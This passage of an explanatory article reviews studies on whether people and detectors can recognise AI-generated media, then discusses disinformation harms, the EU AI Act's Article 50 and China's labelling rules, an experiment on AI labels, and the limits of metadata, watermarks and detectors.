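| CelebDF++ videos | Shykula and colleagues | 75.5% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 1.3 |
| DeepSpeak v2 videos | Shykula and colleagues | 72.8% | 69.8% | 71.3% | 1.1 |

The newer videos were harder to recognise on average, but detection rates varied widely between generators. The students identified 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 as AI-generated, but only 25.2% of those LTX 2.3 produced from a real opening frame. The second figure is close to the 24% expected if people cannot see any difference, so the students could not distinguish those clips from real ones.

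Automatic detectors also did poorly on DF26. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. They measured AUROC, the probability (in percent) that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so guessing scores 50. The detectors scored between 75.6 and 94.3 on CelebDF++ but only between 44.0 and 69.7 on DF26.

Much of that failure came from old training data. When the researchers retrained one of the best detectors on clips from a single new generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, its average score across generators rose from 76.0 to 82.3 on the clips used for this test, and it scored above 93 on three of the four commercial systems. Retraining it on LTX 2.3 instead lowered the average to 72.3. Detectors also pick up different traces than people do. Three of them scored around 80 on the LTX clips that fooled the students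 most.

#### Why accuracy does not simply fall

The students found some newer fakes easier to detect than older ones. They caught 75.2% of the clips from Wan 2.6, compared with 52.1% of the text-prompted clips from its predecessor, Wan 2.2. They caught only 47.6% of the oldest fakes, which were face swaps from Celeb-DF v2, a collection published in 2020. Each figure rests on roughly a hundred answers and has a margin of error of about ten points, but the differences between Wan 2.6 and the other two are larger than that.

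One likely reason is that some fakes contain more real material than others. A face swap leaves most of a genuine video unchanged, while a system given only a text prompt generates the whole scene. Shykula and colleagues tested three generators both with a real starting frame and from text alone, and the real frame made the fakes harder to spot for two of them.

Something similar may explain the portraits. StyleGAN2, which generated the 2022 faces, was trained only on the Flickr collection that also supplied the real photographs, so its output closely matched them in style. ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, by contrast, make many kinds of images. A more capable generator can still have a recognisable look. Kim and Kim's participants often reported looking for a painting-like appearance or odd textures, and phone users who did so were more accurate.

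The studies also differ in their viewers and procedures. Kim and Kim recruited people through social media with a game-like test, which probably attracted people who enjoy spotting fakes. They also gave participants four practice portraits with feedback. They say their results do not show that people have improved since earlier studies.

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a 30-minute training session with examples made analysts better at telling real images from AI-generated ones. Earlier training had helped people catch fakes but had not helped them recognise real images.

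Experience seems to have an even larger effect on text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked frequent users to judge 300 English articles, some written by humans and some by models including GPT-4o. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article. They had an advantage over a survey participant who judges a single paragraph alone, because they read whole articles and pooled their answers. Still, the machine-written articles contained clues that most readers miss.

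## What follows for disinformation policy

Frank and colleagues write that perfect technical detection "seems unattainable", so research should turn from how to avoid generative AI to how to live with it. For example, they suggest studying whether people accept machine-written news, summaries of product reviews or chatbots for therapy. They want policymakers to regulate generated media proactively, but to base the rules on scientific evidence and take human perception into account.

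The press statements are more alarmed in tone. In Koltermann's, Holz points to the 2024 European and American elections and calls the political use of AI-generated media "a major threat to our democracy". CASA adds in its statement that automatic detection should stay at the forefront of research and that the public's media literacy must keep improving. The call for detection is slightly at odds with the paper's advice, although an imperfect detector can still be useful.

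Misinformation is false or misleading information, and it becomes disinformation when someone spreads it in order to deceive. An argument from the survey to a policy against disinformation needs four premises:

1. People cannot tell whether a person or a machine made a piece of media.
2. As a result, they believe false claims that others make with it.
3. These false beliefs cause harm on a scale that matters.
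4. The proposed measure would reduce that harm.

Frank and colleagues tested only whether people can recognise AI-generated media. Participants did not say whether they believed the news items, whether they would share them or how they would vote. Most of the stimuli, such as portraits and passages of literature, did not make factual claims the way a news report does.

### From undetected fakes to harm

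People who cannot tell that an image is AI-generated may still recognise that the claim it accompanies is false, because an image's origin does not determine whether a claim is true. A genuine photograph with a false caption can mislead people, and a generated image can illustrate a true story. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) showed people social media posts and asked whether they believed the claims. Participants rejected false claims with unlabelled AI-generated images 82.1% of the time. The researchers had picked realistic images, so spotting the fakes was probably not the main reason. But they had also told participants to look for false claims, which people scrolling through a feed rarely do.

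The premise holds best for impersonation, where the false claim is about who is speaking. Frank and colleagues mention criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice and took $243,000 from a British company. In 2024, CNN reported that a finance worker had paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Anyone who recognised the voice or face as artificial would presumably not have sent the money. Harm is also easy to establish in these cases because the victims can count their losses. The survey therefore supports measures against fraud more directly than measures to protect elections, even though its participants heard strangers' voices, not imitations of people they knew.

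The evidence is thinner for politics. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Donald Trump shared fabricated images of Taylor Swift supporting him, and that a generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down the stock market. These cases show that fakes can reach many people and, in the second case, move prices, but not that a fake changed anyone's vote.

Some researchers think fears about AI-generated misinformation are overstated. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. In their view, misinformation is already plentiful, most people see little of it, and those who look for it find it without AI. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), found no deceptive intent in half of their cases. They judged that people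 could have produced the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

Both arguments are good reasons to doubt that generated media swung the 2024 elections, but they are weaker as forecasts. A collection of known cases cannot include fakes that nobody noticed, and the survey makes it plausible that such fakes exist. Generators have also improved since those elections.

Fakes could also do harm by making people doubt genuine material. In Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis of 67 papers, cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people were more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news. In the 2022 survey, participants did not rate 23% to 42% of the real stimuli as human-made, depending on the group. A campaign that only warns people about convincing fakes could increase that doubt.

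### What the labelling laws require

An AI label is a visible notice that content was made with AI. Lawmakers in the European Union and China have made such labels a central part of their response to generated media.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, must mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must visibly or audibly disclose deepfakes. The Act defines these as generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also label text that they generate with AI and publish to inform people on matters of public interest. Such text is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and if someone also holds editorial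 responsibility for publishing it. A spell-check does not count as review. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the deadline for adding machine-readable marks to 2 December 2026 for providers whose systems were on the market before August. It did not postpone deployers' duty to label deepfakes.

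A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with Article 50. The European Commission (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Commission's list of signatories includes neither Midjourney nor Lightricks, the company behind the LTX videos that students could not tell from real ones. Companies that do not sign must still comply with Article 50, but have to show by other means that they do.

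For disinformation, the largest gap is the definition of a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Act does not cover a private person who generates deepfakes and spreads them on social media, unless that person regularly earns money from it or otherwise acts professionally. Under these rules, the teenager who invented a candidate for Congress probably would not have had to label the portrait. Large platforms have separate obligations under the Digital Services Act, and the provider's machine-readable mark should still be in the file, but neither helps much if the person uses a tool that adds no mark.

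China's rules are broader. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible or audible labels on generated material that could mislead the public, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Users must declare generated content when they post it. Platforms must check the metadata and label a post as generated if they find a hidden label, possibly generated if the user has declared it, or suspected of being generated if they find only other traces of AI. The Measures also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

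The case for such laws depends on their purpose. In the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen says Europeans have a right to know whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read. If people cannot tell for themselves, someone has to inform them, so this justification needs little more than the first premise. But the Commission also promises a lower risk of deception and manipulation, which is a claim about how labels affect people's beliefs.

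### What labels did in an experiment

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested that claim. Four of the nine researchers, Ricker, Schönherr, Fischer and Holz, had also worked on the 2022 survey. The team began with five focus groups, in which 18 people from the United States and the EU discussed AI labels. Many liked the idea, but half also said that a label would make them see the content more negatively.

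In April 2025, the team ran a preregistered survey with 1,354 participants, about half from the United States and half from the EU. Everyone judged the same 24 posts, each with a caption and an image. Six posts covered each combination of claim (true or false) and image (human-made or AI-generated). The researchers took most of the posts from fact-checking sites. They found too few true claims with AI-generated images, so they made their own by rewriting the captions of false posts.

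Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. The first saw no labels. The second saw the label "AI-Generated" on every AI-generated image and no others. For the last group, a third of the images were mislabelled, with some AI-generated images left unlabelled and some human-made ones labelled "AI-Generated". Participants then said whether they believed each claim and how confident they were.

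The results suggest that people treated the label itself as a judgement on whether the claim was true. If labels had instead made people examine posts more carefully, whether every post or only the labelled ones, people should have become better at separating true claims from false ones.

Across the two groups that saw labels, participants rejected more false claims with AI-generated images than the group without labels did, but they also believed fewer true claims with such images. They also believed more false claims with human-made images. Their belief in true claims with human-made images did not clearly differ. The table gives the change in the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) compared with the group without labels. Readers can calculate these figures from the regression that Höltervennhoff and colleagues published, though rounding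 makes them uncertain by several points.

| Claim and image | All labels correct | A third of images mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated image | +47% | +4% |
| True claim, AI-generated image | −28% | −10% |
| False claim, human-made image | −18% | −11% |
| True claim, human-made image | +8% | 0% |

Overall, labels did not help people judge the claims. Their ability to separate true claims from false ones (sensitivity, or d′) was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a tiny and barely significant drop.

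Even the intended benefit was small. Participants believed 15.1% of the false claims with AI-generated images when the image carried a label, against 17.9% when it did not. This also bears on the second premise, because a label supplies the information that people cannot get by looking. If ignorance of an image's origin were the main reason for believing false claims, belief should have dropped much further. Some participants may have overlooked or distrusted the labels, but that would happen on real platforms too.

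Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe the pattern as overreliance. Participants used AI labels, which indicate how an image was made, to decide whether the caption was true. One explanation for their greater trust in unlabelled posts is the implied truth effect, which Pennycook and colleagues found with warnings on false news. When a platform marks some posts as false, people assume that it has checked the others and found nothing wrong. With AI labels, this assumption is wrong because the platform may not have checked the unlabelled posts, and any check would cover only the image's origin. Labels might also draw attention to AI and away from ordinary deception. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and Altay and Gilardi found no such effect on unlabelled headlines when they tested AI labels on news.

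The researchers paired AI-generated images with true and false claims equally often, so the label gave no information about whether a claim was true. On a platform where realistic AI-generated images mostly accompany false claims, a label would be some evidence against the claim, so participants who relied on it may have been following a reasonable habit. Few news organisations illustrate true stories with realistic generated images, so lost trust in such stories probably matters little for now. Greater trust in misleading photographs is more worrying because such photographs are common.

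Mislabelling is the more serious problem for policy. When a third of the images were mislabelled, the gain on false claims with AI-generated images almost disappeared. The experiment also spread the errors equally across true and false claims, but in practice people who want to deceive have a reason to avoid labels. Missing labels would then be most common on deceptive posts, where they do the most damage.

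Users would not necessarily notice labelling errors. In the group with perfect labelling, 67.3% thought they had seen unlabelled AI-generated images, although there were none. The question may have prompted this answer, but the answer also fits the 2022 finding, since people who cannot recognise generated images cannot check the labels by eye.

About three quarters of the participants who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms. Höltervennhoff and colleagues do not recommend abandoning labels, but conclude that they should complement safeguards such as deleting misinformation and educating users, not replace them. They also want platforms to explain that a label means that content is AI-generated, not that it is false, and to let people appeal against incorrect labels.

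### Metadata, watermarks, detectors and training

The 2022 survey's best argument for provenance metadata is that if people cannot judge a file's origin by looking or listening, they need another source of information. Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file that records how it was made and edited. In the C2PA standard, which several platforms have adopted, the software that creates an image records the tool's name, the author and the editing history, then signs the record cryptographically so that later tampering can be detected. The code of practice calls for providers to use signed metadata of this kind, and IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, notes that only C2PA currently meets its criteria.

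Metadata are easy to lose. A screenshot does not carry them over, some platforms strip them on upload, and a forger can choose a tool that never adds them. They are more useful for proving that something is genuine, because an honest photographer wants to keep them intact. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" on videos whose metadata confirm it. The survey's participants doubted many real clips and faces, so this use deserves at least as much attention as marking fakes.

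A watermark is a signal in the content itself, such as a pattern of tiny changes to an image's pixels that software can detect but viewers cannot see. It can survive a screenshot, which is why the code calls for watermarks in addition to metadata. But a provider has to insert the watermark, and people who run an openly available model on their own computers can often turn this off. A missing watermark therefore does not prove that an image is real. Text is even harder to watermark, because the signal is a statistical pattern in the choice of words, and rewriting weakens it. Uuk (2026), in *The Watermarking Era*, reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its Claude models under the new rules.

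Automatic detectors need no cooperation from whoever made the fake. The survey supports research on them insofar as it shows that unaided people do poorly, but it does not show that machines do better, and older detectors failed badly on the new videos in DF26. When fakes are rare, even a good detector can be wrong about most of the images it flags. Suppose 1% of the images on a platform are AI-generated, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. Out of 10,000 images, it flags 90 fakes and 495 real photographs, so about 85% of its flags are wrong. Such a tool can help a fact-checker decide what to examine first, but a platform should not turn its output directly into labels. Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their pictures.

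The case for media literacy training is mixed. In the survey, most of the literacy scores were linked more to a tendency to favour one answer than to better detection, although short training with examples has helped people recognise AI-generated images in other studies. Training in visual clues also becomes outdated as generators change. If training mainly teaches suspicion, it will reduce belief in true information. Hoes and colleagues, whom Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite, found that several common measures against misinformation also made people more sceptical of authentic information.

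Teaching people to check the source avoids much of this, because they don't have to see or hear a flaw. In Koltermann's press release, Schönherr suggests supporting people with automated fact-checking, which also focuses on whether a text is true rather than how it was made. People can similarly guard against fraud by confirming a request through a second channel or with a shared secret. In 2024, Fortune reported that a Ferrari executive had stopped a scammer who was imitating the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, by asking a question that only Vigna could answer.
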